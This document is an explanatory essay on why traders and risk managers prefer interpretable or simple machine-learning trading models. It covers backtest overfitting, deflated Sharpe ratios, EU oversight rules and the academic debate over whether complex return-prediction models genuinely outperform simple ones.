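# Traders' demands for explainable or simple models in machine-learning trading

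## How a machine-learning trading model is built and who must approve it

Machine-learning trading uses models that a computer has fitted to past market data, either to forecast prices or to decide what to buy and sell. Some of these models are short equations that a person could check with a pocket calculator. Others are deep neural networks with a million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow how they turn market data into a forecast. The researchers who build the models don't choose between the two kinds alone, because traders have to work with the resulting orders, risk managers have to limit them, and somebody senior has to answer for the losses. Interviews with people in these jobs record why some of them insist on a model they can understand, even when a more complicated one appears to perform better. AI laboratories face a related choice about how much capability to give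 up for systems that their overseers can follow.

### Predicting a price one second ahead

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises firms that trade at high frequency with their own money, and it surveyed and interviewed a sample of them in 2022. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* explains their methods through an invented firm that wants to predict the price of a share, XYZ, one second from now.

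The firm's data come from the limit order book, which lists all standing offers to buy and sell the share at each price. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the best ask, and the mid-price is halfway between them. The firm tries to forecast the mid-price, although Sirignano (2016) pointed out in *Deep Learning for Limit Order Books* that nobody can trade at it.

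From the order book the firm computes features, which are the numbers it feeds into the model. The recent price trend is one. Another common one is order imbalance, which Wang (2025), in *Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books*, writes as

(quantity at the best bid − quantity at the best ask) ÷ (quantity at the best bid + quantity at the best ask).

With 800 shares wanted and 200 on offer, imbalance is 0.6. It runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers).

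A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

forecast change in mid-price = w₀ + w₁ × imbalance + w₂ × trend.

Suppose w₀ is 0, w₁ is 0.5 cents and w₂ is 0.1. If imbalance is 0.6 and the price has risen 2 cents over the last ten seconds, the model forecasts a rise of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 cents. The weights come from supervised learning. The firm gives the computer data on many past moments and what the price did next, and the computer learns the weights by adjusting them until the sum of the squared forecast errors is as small as possible.

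A deep neural network can do the same job from the same data. It passes the inputs through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns every negative number into zero) and passes the result on. The nonlinear functions let the network capture effects that a weighted sum can't, such as imbalance mattering only when the gap between bid and ask is narrow. They also leave individual weights without a fixed meaning, because each weight's effect on the forecast depends on the state of all the units around it. *DeepLOB* (2018), a well-known network for this task, has about 60,000 weights. *Event History Over Scale* (2026) compares a compact design with current networks that have more than a million weights, and reports similar forecasts at five to eight times the speed, which matters to a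 firm that has one second to act.

Neither simple models nor neural networks forecast better in every test. Sirignano trained and tested models on 489 US stocks, using about 50 terabytes of raw data, and found that neural networks strongly outperformed logistic regression (the version of linear regression that forecasts a category, such as "up" or "down"). Wang compared six models on Bitcoin quotes. In forecasting whether the price would go up, stay flat or go down one second ahead, logistic regression scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and DeepLOB, a neural network, scored 0.41. At a tenth of a second ahead, DeepLOB scored 0.41 and logistic regression 0.38. But Wang used only the first 100,000 snapshots of one day, less than three hours of trading, which gives a neural network little data to learn from.

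### Testing a model on the past

Before a firm risks money on a model, it runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. The danger is overfitting, which means fitting the noise in that data as well as any real pattern. A regression with 5,000 inputs, fitted to price moves over 5,000 past seconds, can reproduce every move exactly, even if the inputs are random numbers. Such a model would have perfect in-sample results (results on the data used to fit it), but its forecasts would be worthless.

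Researchers hold back some data when building a model and then test the model on it, which is called out-of-sample testing. With prices, the held-back data should come later in time, because a model in live trading can learn only from the past. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (2026) uses ten days of trading in five Finnish stocks. It trains on the first days, tests on the next one, then extends the training period and repeats. Information from the future can still leak in through small choices. In *Event History Over Scale*, the cut-off for what counts as a "flat" price would have to come from past data only in live trading, and the paper warns readers not to take its absolute scores as achievable online.

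Forecasting scores don't measure profit, so firms also judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy that earns 8 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, with yearly volatility of 10 per cent, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

Any such figure is an estimate from a limited stretch of history, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far off it is likely to be. If each year's return is independent of the last, the standard error is roughly √((1 + S²/2) ÷ T), where S is the yearly ratio and T the number of years. For modest ratios the S² term hardly matters, and the error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. (Lo also warned against the usual shortcut of multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one, which goes wrong when one month's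 return is related to the next.)

These errors are large. After four years the standard error is 0.5, so a strategy with no merit will show a ratio of 1 or better about one time in forty. A quant who tries a hundred worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best one to show a ratio of about 1.1 by luck. Comparing two models is no easier. If an opaque model backtests at 0.9 and a simple one at 0.6, and their returns have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is again about 1/√T, so even ten years of data leave an error about as large as the gap. The error is smaller if the two models make nearly the same trades.

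High-frequency firms mostly avoid this problem because a strategy with a ratio of 8 can be proven within a few months. For strategies that hold positions for weeks or months, the track record may never show which model is better.

### From forecast to order

In its bulletin *Market Watch*, the AFM describes a typical set-up in which a machine-learning model predicts a theoretical price and the trading algorithm then uses that prediction to make its decision. In the simplest version, a programmer writes the second step by hand, as "if the price will be higher in one second, send a buy order". This order rule is the same whether the forecast comes from a rule that experienced traders agreed on (if the price rose more than 1 per cent in the past ten seconds, expect it to keep rising) or from a logistic regression with 1,000 features.

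That toy rule would lose money. If the best bid is 100.00 and the best ask is 100.02, a firm that buys on a forecast rise of half a cent pays 100.02 and can sell a second later at about 100.005. Real order rules have to allow for the gap between bid and ask, and a person can read and change those rules even when the forecast is opaque.

The AFM calls this arrangement *implicit* use of machine learning. In *explicit* use, the model chooses the orders itself. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, where the program tries actions in a simulated or real market and learns to favour those that led to profit. The programmer defines the possible actions but doesn't know beforehand which one the model will pick. The AFM did not find any use of reinforcement learning at the firms it examined.

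Trading algorithms of both kinds differ from execution algorithms, which carry out a decision that somebody has already made. A pension fund that wants 100,000 shares may hand the order to a program that splits it up over the day to avoid driving up the price. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, makes the same distinction in its rules on how firms test, control and review algorithmic trading. The testing rules don't apply to an algorithm that only picks investments and leaves people to place the orders by hand. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, takes a similar view in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't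 algorithmic either. A program that sets the price, timing or size of the order falls within it, even if a person clicks to approve the order. The same neural network can therefore face the full set of checks at one desk and almost none at another, depending on how each desk uses it.

### Who decides about a new model

The quant, the researcher who builds the model, chooses its features and type and decides which candidate to put forward. The quant also knows how many candidates failed first, which matters because testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will backtest well by luck.

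A trader then decides whether to use the model and how much money to put behind it. In an investment fund, this is the job of the portfolio manager, who is responsible for what the fund holds. Once the model is running, the same person decides whether to leave it alone, override it or switch it off.

Risk managers limit the damage the model could do. RTS 6 requires them to be separate from the trading desk, and before deployment the firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits on individual orders together, and a trader should not be able to override hard limits alone. Compliance staff, who watch for breaches of law and market rules, need at least "a general understanding" of how the algorithms work and enough authority to challenge the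 people running them.

Senior management names the person who authorises deployment, and that person must also sign off any substantial update. Each year the risk function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, which senior management must approve. Firms regularly refit the weights of machine-learning models, which makes it hard to define what counts as an update. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

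Outside investors don't vote on particular models, but they decide whether to invest and when to withdraw their money. Refusing or withdrawing money can hurt a firm more than rejecting one model would. A proprietary firm trades its own capital, so it has no outside investors.

RTS 6 does not require a public authority to approve each model in advance. The supervisor normally becomes involved afterwards and can ask for the paperwork. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the Dutch supervisor, the AFM, announced that it would request validation reports from a number of firms and banks, and that it expects their algorithms to be "explainable, auditable". ESMA also writes in non-binding guidance that algorithms should be explainable.

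### Simple, interpretable and explained

People in these discussions often use "explainable", "simple" and "interpretable" interchangeably, but the terms can mean different things. A simple model has few components. An interpretable model has workings that a person can read directly. An explained model has a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards.

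A model can have one of these properties without the others. A regression on three scores bought from a data vendor is simple, but nobody can read it if the vendor won't disclose what the scores measure. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) discusses generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the curves. Such a model can have many parts, but each part is still readable.

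*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* says the most complex model a person of normal cognition can understand is a regression with two variables or a decision tree two levels deep. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, allows a little more, citing the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two.

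People tend to call a linear regression simple because it is one line of algebra, of a kind taught to first-year students. But a trading model can have a great many inputs, and the AFM found some with hundreds and even thousands of features. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a stricter test of simplicity, which is whether a person could take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the forecast in reasonable time. A regression with 5,000 inputs fails this test when its forecast expires in one second, because the 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions would take a person about fourteen hours at five seconds each.

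Reading the weights one by one doesn't work either when many inputs are nearly identical. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes linear regression as a model that people can understand part by part, which seems right for a handful of distinct inputs. But trading firms use many versions of the same feature, such as imbalance over the last 10 microseconds and over the last 20. Because the two numbers are nearly identical, the regression may give one a weight of +3 and the other −2.5, which add up to a sensible 0.5. A risk manager who looked only at the second weight would conclude that eager buyers push the price down. Lipton makes the same point with flu vaccination, whose link to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy. He concludes that a linear model with very many inputs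 can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

I think it would be wrong to say the regression has no advantage left.

A linear model with 5,000 inputs still helps anyone who has to account for a trade, because each forecast splits exactly into 5,000 contributions. A quant can add these up by family and report, for example, that the imbalance features together added 0.4 cents to the forecast and the trend features subtracted 0.1. This report is an explanation after the fact, but it involves no approximation. A deep network's forecast has no such built-in split, so quants have to impose one with a separate method such as Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs according to what each adds. Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one because the second model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original everywhere, the firm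 could discard the original.

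## Simplicity as a working rule among quants

Quants who build trading models apply a looser standard of understanding than Lipton's step-by-step test. For *The virtue of simplicity* (2020), the social scientist Kristian Bondo Hansen interviewed quants who apply machine learning to finance and studied how they keep their models manageable. He found that when quants claim to understand a model, or to have a "feel" for it, they mean that they grasp its basic logic and can interpret its output, not that they can account for every detail.

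By this standard, a quant can understand even a regression with 5,000 inputs. The quant may know that the model mostly buys when buyers outnumber sellers, and may notice if it starts selling at those times. The same quant could get to know a neural network that well. But a risk manager can't easily check one person's feel for a model.

To keep models understandable in this way, quants use Ockham's razor, the principle of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham that "things should not be multiplied without necessity". For a modeller, this means leaving out any input, layer or rule that the model can do without. Hansen describes the razor as a rule of thumb. Quants also use it to make model-building more predictable, which makes it easier to hold somebody accountable for the result. CAIA's *Humans are Not Obsolete*, an article for investment professionals, quotes Hansen as saying that he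 first took the quants' "preoccupation" with the razor for blind reliance on a contested principle, but later saw it as a sign of how much human judgement still matters in automated finance.

Quants have to weigh the rule against deadlines. At a London conference in 2018, Hansen heard a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank present a model for spotting anomalies in financial data. When someone asked why the team had run so few tests, the presenter replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

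Interviews record how quants describe their work. They can't establish whether these quants' models are smaller than other people's, or whether they make more money. (Hansen and Christian Borch's larger interview study covers the opaque models that firms refuse and the ones they accept.)

### The case for small models, and its weak points

According to Hansen's earlier conference abstract, *Handling Complex Financial Models* (2019), practitioners use Occam's razor to make models more accurate and less prone to error, and to keep some human judgement in a largely automated process.

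The accuracy argument for keeping models small is that market data are noisy and markets change, so a flexible model will fit the noise as well as the pattern. People can't see this happening inside a model they can't follow. Much of this argument appears in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018), by Arnott, an investment manager, Harvey, a finance professor, and Markowitz, a Nobel laureate in economics.

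Their evidence on noise is mostly the shortage of data. About 55 years of good US share data amount to fewer than 700 monthly observations, which they consider far too few for most machine learning and "impossibly small" for deep learning. As evidence of change, they cite eight popular factors (characteristics that investors use to pick stocks), which returned an average of 5.8 per cent a year before researchers published them and 2.4 per cent afterwards. Some of that drop may come from investors copying the factors, and some from luck in the original results.

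The shortage of data depends on the trading horizon, though. A firm forecasting one second ahead collects 700 observations in under twelve minutes. Neighbouring seconds resemble each other, so these are worth less than 700 independent observations, but after a few months the firm still has millions. Arnott and colleagues accept this and exempt tick data (records of individual trades and quotes) from their complaint. Changing markets don't clearly favour small models either. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge*, point out that simplifying assumptions help a model when they are right and badly hurt it when they are wrong. A two-variable rule that suited the market of 2010 may be unable to represent the market of 2026, however often the firm refits it.

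It is also hard to say which models are flexible. Dubova and colleagues distinguish between having few components and being able to fit few patterns, and a model can have one property without the other. A nonlinear formula with a single adjustable number can trace the outline of an elephant. A model with thousands of weights can be quite rigid if the fitting procedure penalises large weights, a technique called regularisation. Some models with far more weights than data points forecast well, although researchers dispute whether this holds for share returns.

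Anyone can check a model for overfitting by testing it on new data, so the weakest premise in the case for simple models is that people need to understand a model to catch the problem. Reading a model is also less reliable than it sounds. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a one-variable regression and didn't notice. In a controlled study of investors designing automated trading strategies, Guecioueur (2023) found that inexperienced investors favoured familiar variables and gave too little weight to the ones that predicted returns. They overcame this with experience, so the finding applies less to professionals, but it suggests that a model can feel sensible because its inputs are familiar.

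Some practitioners reject the argument altogether. Dario Villani runs Duality Group, a New York hedge fund that uses machine learning to forecast and execute trades. In a Risk.net podcast, *Dario Villani on managing a hedge fund with machine learning*, he defends what the outlet calls "against-the-tide views on interpretability and overfitting". He thinks machine learning captures complex systems such as markets better than any traditional model.

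It may take decades of new data to show that a monthly trading strategy is overfitted, but a person who can read the strategy may spot the problem in an afternoon. The usefulness of this speed depends on how easily a bad strategy can look good, which can be calculated.

### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Suppose a quant tests 100 strategies on ten years of data, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. By Lo's formula, the standard error of each measured ratio is about 1/√10, or 0.32. Most of the measured ratios will fall between −0.6 and 0.6, but the quant will pick the strategy with the highest one.

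Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good that one should look. For N independent worthless strategies and y years of data, the expected best ratio is roughly

(1/√y) × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))],

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With N = 100, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. Multiplying by 0.32 gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, which many investors would be glad to have.

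With 1,000 strategies, the bracket rises to 3.26 and the best ratio to about 1.03. Testing ten times as many strategies adds only 0.23 to the best ratio, but it lets many more worthless strategies pass the usual test. That test requires a single strategy's ratio to be two standard errors above zero, or 0.63 over ten years. About 2 of the 100 worthless strategies will pass it, and about 23 of the 1,000.

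A good strategy can easily get lost among them. If one of the 100 is genuine, with a true ratio of 0.5, it will come top only about one time in five. If it is one of 1,000, it will come top about 6 per cent of the time.

None of this arithmetic involves the size of the models. All 1,000 strategies could be one-line rules. Bailey and colleagues consider a strategy with just seven on/off settings, which is simple by most people's standards. Seven settings make 128 versions, and if the versions trade independently, the best should show a ratio of about 0.8 over ten years, or 2.6 over a single year. They also generated 1,000 days of purely random prices and searched 8,800 calendar rules of the kind "buy on this day of the month, hold for this long". The best rule was to buy on the eleventh business day and hold for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search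 gave a less than 1 per cent chance that the true ratio was below zero. (Because the rules overlapped so much, 1.27 is only about what 100 unrelated strategies would produce over four years.)

Holding back data doesn't fully solve the problem of overfitting. Arnott and colleagues describe a strategy that bought New York shares with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and bet against those with U. It did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. It earned nearly 6 per cent a year above its benchmark, gained almost 50 per cent during the financial crisis and rarely traded.

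A simple rule with no merit can pass a test on new data by chance. Suppose a rule buys stocks with one letter in one of three positions of the ticker and sells stocks with a different letter in the same position. There are 26 × 25 × 3 = 1,950 such rules. If none has merit, about 44 will pass a two-standard-error test in the first half of the data, and about one of those 44 will pass again in the second half. The researcher who finds it can truthfully report a simple rule that was chosen on one set of data and confirmed on another.

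Domingos concludes in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that the same model should have a different expected error depending on how the researcher found it. A rule written down and tested once deserves more trust than the identical rule picked out of 1,950. The rule is the same length in both cases, so applying Ockham's razor to the finished model can't distinguish them.

Model size still matters because a larger model has more settings for a quant to vary, and each variation is another trial. But a quant who tests thousands of tiny models has the same problem of too many trials.

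### Stating a reason, counting the trials, cutting the ratio

Practitioners' first remedy for this is to state an economic reason for a strategy before looking at the data, which would have ruled out the ticker rule because nobody would have proposed it in advance. Arnott and colleagues put this step at the top of their protocol. A reason written afterwards is nearly worthless, because the researcher could have found one for the opposite result too.

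Arnott and colleagues cite harder cases from a search of 2.1 million strategies, of which 17 survived strict statistical corrections. One of them ranks companies by long-term debt issued minus preferred stock redeemed, divided by the minimum rent due four years ahead. Its statistical significance nearly reaches the threshold physicists set for the Higgs boson. Arnott and colleagues still don't trust it because they see little or no economic basis for it, and they may well be right. But their verdict depends on their own judgment of what makes economic sense, and a habit like the one Guecioueur found could lead such judgments to rule out real patterns that look odd. They also admit that a rule is never quite proposed "in advance", because a researcher who proposes one about market crashes today already knows when past crashes happened.

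The protocol's next remedy is for researchers to record every model and variable they tried, including the failures. The count is usually larger than it looks. Someone who starts with 20 variables and tests two products of pairs has run 22 tests, but Arnott and colleagues would count all 190 possible pairs, because the researcher chose two from among them. Someone who tests a list of 20 variables and stops when the first one works was lucky with the order of the list. If a quant revises a model after it fails on held-back data, a second test on that data no longer counts as out-of-sample.

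Trials are hard to count when they resemble each other. Twenty nearly identical strategies amount to one trial, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) corrects for an estimated number of independent trials instead of the number of configurations run. An honest count matters more when the search is automated. *VST* (2026), which uses AI agents to look for trading strategies, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that the breadth of the search inflates it. There is some evidence against pure luck, since all 20 scored at least 1.50 during development, above the level that luck alone should reach, and only 47 of the 852 managed that.

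Once a quant knows how many strategies were tested, they can discount the Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu (2015) report in *Backtesting* that practitioners commonly cut it in half. This rule is crude. Halving a ratio of 0.8 that came from luck leaves 0.4, when the right answer is zero, and halving a ratio of 8 that a high-frequency firm has proven in live trading discards good information.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, tie the discount to the number of trials. Their method compares a strategy with the best result that luck should produce, instead of with zero. If returns are roughly normal and the yearly ratio is modest, the calculation is close to

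Φ((S − S₀) × √y),

where S is the measured ratio, S₀ is the best ratio expected from luck, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take a ratio of 0.9 over ten years. If the quant tried only that strategy, S₀ is zero and the score is 0.998. If it was the best of 100, S₀ is 0.8 and the score drops to 0.62. If it was the best of 1,000, the score is 0.34, which is worse than a coin flip. The full formula also marks down strategies that earn small steady gains and now and then lose a lot, because their ratios flatter them.

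The table gives the ratio a strategy needs for a score of 0.95, assuming independent trials and ten years of normally distributed daily returns.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.55 |

When the test history is short, the best result expected from luck can be too high for any strategy to beat. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and had 139 days of test data. The best Sharpe ratio expected from luck was 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the paper's strategies came near it.

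*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still show materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

Only the first of these remedies requires anyone to understand the model. A computer can count trials and deflate a Sharpe ratio for a neural network as easily as for a one-line rule.

### Better forecasts or human control

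Quants use Occam's razor for two purposes, better forecasts and human control, and both usually lead to the same small model. It is hard to tell from interviews which purpose matters more to a quant, so it helps to imagine a case where a small model serves only one of them.

If small models turn out to forecast worse, a quant who cares only about forecasts should stop preferring them. A quant who wants control would still have a reason to keep a model that people can follow, but would earn less by doing so. If an opaque strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.9 and a simple one 0.6, and both run at 10 per cent volatility, the simple one earns 3 percentage points less, which is $30 million a year on a fund of $1 billion.

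If small models forecast better but gave people no useful control, firms would still use them, though nobody would need to read them. The fitting procedure could choose the model's size through regularisation, and the firm could use the trial count and the deflated Sharpe ratio to decide whether to trust the model.

Forecasting needs a person who understands the model only when data are too scarce to separate skill from luck. A judgement about whether the pattern makes sense is then extra evidence, and people can only make that judgement about a model they can follow. This is a good argument for simple models in monthly strategies, but a poor one in high-frequency trading.

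The wish for control looks like the sounder of the two motives, since it doesn't depend on how the argument about forecasting is settled. But it calls for a model with readable parts, however many there are, whereas Ockham's razor favors fewer parts. Dubova and colleagues also describe methods that fit a complex model first and then compress it into a small one that is about as accurate. Fitting the small model directly to the data often gives a worse result. A quant who wants control could therefore start with a complex model and end up with a readable one.

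In practice, Occam's razor often puts the burden of proof on the complex model. Arnott and colleagues want a complex model to beat a linear regression by an economically significant amount before anyone adopts it. That is reasonable advice, but ten years of data can seldom confirm a Sharpe ratio gap as small as 0.3, so the complex model can hardly ever meet that standard. A manager who keeps the simple model can't tell whether the choice costs $30 million a year or nothing. High-frequency traders can find out, so their choices are better evidence of how much profit they would give up for control. That evidence is still ambiguous, because small models also run faster.

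## Whether simpler models predict returns worse

Quants who keep their models small give something up only if larger models would have forecast better. Monthly stock market returns look like the least promising place for a large model, since a quant has only a few hundred of them to learn from. But Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, concluded that a forecaster should use the largest model the computer can handle, even if it has far more weights than there are data points. Economists have been arguing about this ever since. (Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.)

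### Twelve thousand weights, twelve months of data

Kelly and colleagues tried to forecast next month's return on the whole US stock market. Their inputs were 15 numbers that finance researchers have long used for this purpose, including the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, inflation and last month's market return.

To build larger models from the same 15 inputs, they used random Fourier features. The computer adds up the inputs using 15 random weights, doubles the total, and takes its sine and cosine to get two new features. Repeating this 6,000 times with new random weights gives 12,000 features, each a different wavy function of the inputs. A regression on enough of these features can approximate almost any smooth relationship. It amounts to a two-layer neural network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and the computer fits only the second.

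For each forecast, they fitted the 12,000 weights to the previous 12 months. They measure complexity as the number of weights divided by the number of observations. This ratio, c, is 1,000 here.

An ordinary regression can't handle that, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the 12 months perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by minimising

average squared error + z × (sum of squared weights).

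A larger penalty z makes the weights smaller. As z approaches zero, ridge regression gives the smallest weights that fit every month exactly. Researchers call this the ridgeless case.

The strategy then used the forecast to set how much of the market to hold. From 1930 to 2020 the largest model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47, no better than the 0.51 that *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports for owning the market throughout. Combining the two would have done better, because the strategy had an information ratio of 0.31. This ratio is the strategy's average return beyond what its exposure to the market explains, divided by the volatility of that extra return. A fund that held the market and added the right amount of the strategy would have had a Sharpe ratio of about √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.6.

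The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period, and its performance generally improved as the number of features grew past the number of months. Most of the models had larger squared errors than a forecast of zero, but Kelly and colleagues point out that such models can still make money. A forecast that gets the direction right but is three times too big has a large squared error, and a trader can correct for this by trading a third as much.

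### Why the error falls a second time

Suppose a model learns from one past month, when the market rose 1 per cent. If its only feature was 0.1 that month, the feature's weight has to be 10 to fit the month exactly. If the feature is 1 next month, the model forecasts a rise of 10 per cent.

Now give the model 100 features, each a random number of typical size 1. The smallest weights that fit the month exactly are

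weight on feature i = past return × fᵢ ÷ (f₁² + … + f₁₀₀²),

where fᵢ is the value of feature i in the past month. The sum in the brackets is about 100 and almost never comes close to zero, so no weight explodes. If next month's features are unrelated to last month's, the model will typically forecast a move of about 0.1 per cent, up or down.

The forecast error of an unpenalised regression rises as the number of weights approaches the number of observations, peaks when the two are equal, and falls as more weights are added. Statisticians call this double descent. Benign overfitting is when a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still forecasts well.

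The second fall in error can happen even if the model has learned nothing. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the case where returns are pure noise with variance σ² and the features are unrelated to each other. When c is above 1, ridgeless regression adds σ² ÷ (c − 1) to the squared error. The added error is ten times σ² at c = 1.1 and about a thousandth of σ² at c = 1,000. It falls as the model grows because the model's forecasts shrink towards those of a model with no features.

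Kelly and colleagues also proved a stronger result for cases where the true relationship involves more features than the model has. Each added feature then brings the model closer to the truth. With the best choice of z, the expected Sharpe ratio rises with every addition, as long as the features are statistically similar to each other and the relationship doesn't change. A small model that already includes every relevant feature does better than a larger one, but they consider that case unrealistic for markets, which seems right.

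### The forecast as a sum of twelve returns

Put the features for the 12 past months in a table Z with 12 rows and 12,000 columns, the 12 returns in a column r, and today's features in a column x. Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, the constant term in a regression. Their ridge forecast is therefore

x′(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′r,

where ′ swaps rows and columns, I is the identity matrix and λ is 12 times z. Multiplying out shows that (Z′Z + λI)Z′ = Z′(ZZ′ + λI), so the same forecast is also

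x′Z′(ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂.

The first version inverts a matrix with 12,000 rows, and the second inverts one with 12. The forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 monthly returns, however many features the model has. The weights w depend on how similar today's features are to each past month's features, and how similar the past months' features are to each other. The returns affect the weights only because each month's inputs include the previous month's return.

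Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what these weights look like. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is close to exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their 15 inputs. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and almost zero at a distance of 2.

For example, a model might have a training window of two months and no penalty. If today's similarity is 0.6 to last month and 0.3 to the month before, and those two months have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, the formula gives last month's return a weight of 0.66 and the earlier month's return a weight of −0.09. If the market rose 2 per cent last month and fell 1 per cent the month before, the model forecasts a rise of 1.4 per cent.

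Most of the 15 inputs change slowly, so the latest month usually resembles today most and its return gets the largest weight. The strategy therefore buys after the market has risen, which traders call momentum. When the inputs are volatile, every past month resembles today less, so all the weights shrink and the strategy holds less. Nagel calls this combination volatility-timed momentum.

Kelly and colleagues wrote their model as 12,000 weights on random sine waves, which nobody can interpret. A risk manager can understand the same model when it is written as 12 weights on 12 returns.

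### What the critics tested

Nagel tested a rule simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It weights the last 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10, down to 1, and divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the 15 inputs. Its information ratio was 0.39, against 0.26 for the 12,000-feature strategy. (Nagel used the ridgeless version and didn't rescale returns by their volatility, which is why his figure for that strategy is below 0.31.) After he allowed for the simple rule, about two-thirds of the complex strategy's extra return disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

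He then altered the returns so that good months tended to come before bad ones. A model that learns from returns should have stopped buying after rises. The 12,000-feature strategy kept buying after them and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. This follows from the algebra, because the returns barely affect the weights.

Nagel also randomly flipped the sign of each month's surprise in the inputs. This removed most of the inputs' information about returns, but kept how slowly they move and when they are volatile. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. As Nagel accepts, the test can't rule out that the inputs' volatility itself predicts returns.

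Finally, Nagel argues that no one could learn much from 12 months of data. By his calculation, even if returns depended on 12,000 features and the quant knew which ones, 12 months of data would support a yearly Sharpe ratio of only about 0.02. With no noise in returns, the ratio would still be only about 0.1, a third of what Kelly and colleagues found. He cites similar conclusions from Fallahgoul, who derived limits on what any method could learn from samples this small, and from Cartea, Jin and Shi, who showed that measurement errors in the inputs limit the benefit of complexity.

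Guo and colleagues added the missing intercept, which lets a regression fall back on the average return when its features are useless. The 12,000-feature strategy then behaved almost like a bet on the average of the last 12 returns. The two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.86 in the ridgeless case and 0.97 with the penalty Kelly and colleagues preferred. The features' contribution beyond the average was not statistically significant.

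When Guo and colleagues set the penalty automatically from past data each month, the result was the largest penalty available 48 per cent of the time. That penalty is so heavy that the model becomes the plain 12-month average. They also proved that if the features have no predictive value, the best penalty is infinite. In the typical month the fitted model was as flexible as a regression with about 2.5 free parameters, though it nominally had 12,000.

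Kelly and colleagues' version did well without an intercept because the slow inputs hardly change in 12 months, so the features can act as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's 12-month mean to prevent this, still without adding an intercept, the Sharpe ratio dropped from 0.46 to 0.12.

Performance also depends on the period. From 1975 to 2020, the strategy with an intercept had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market. Kelly and colleagues had already reported that their information ratio was about half as large in the later half of their sample.

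Buncic made a different criticism, which Guo and colleagues and Nagel both describe. Because the features are random, Kelly and colleagues drew them 1,000 times, measured performance for each draw and averaged the results. Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, which is closer to what a trader would do. When he did this and added an intercept, larger models no longer did better than smaller ones.

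### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Their answer to Buncic is good. Averaging the forecasts of many small models produces a large model. The average of 1,000 two-feature models depends on 2,000 features, so Buncic's result doesn't show that two features are enough.

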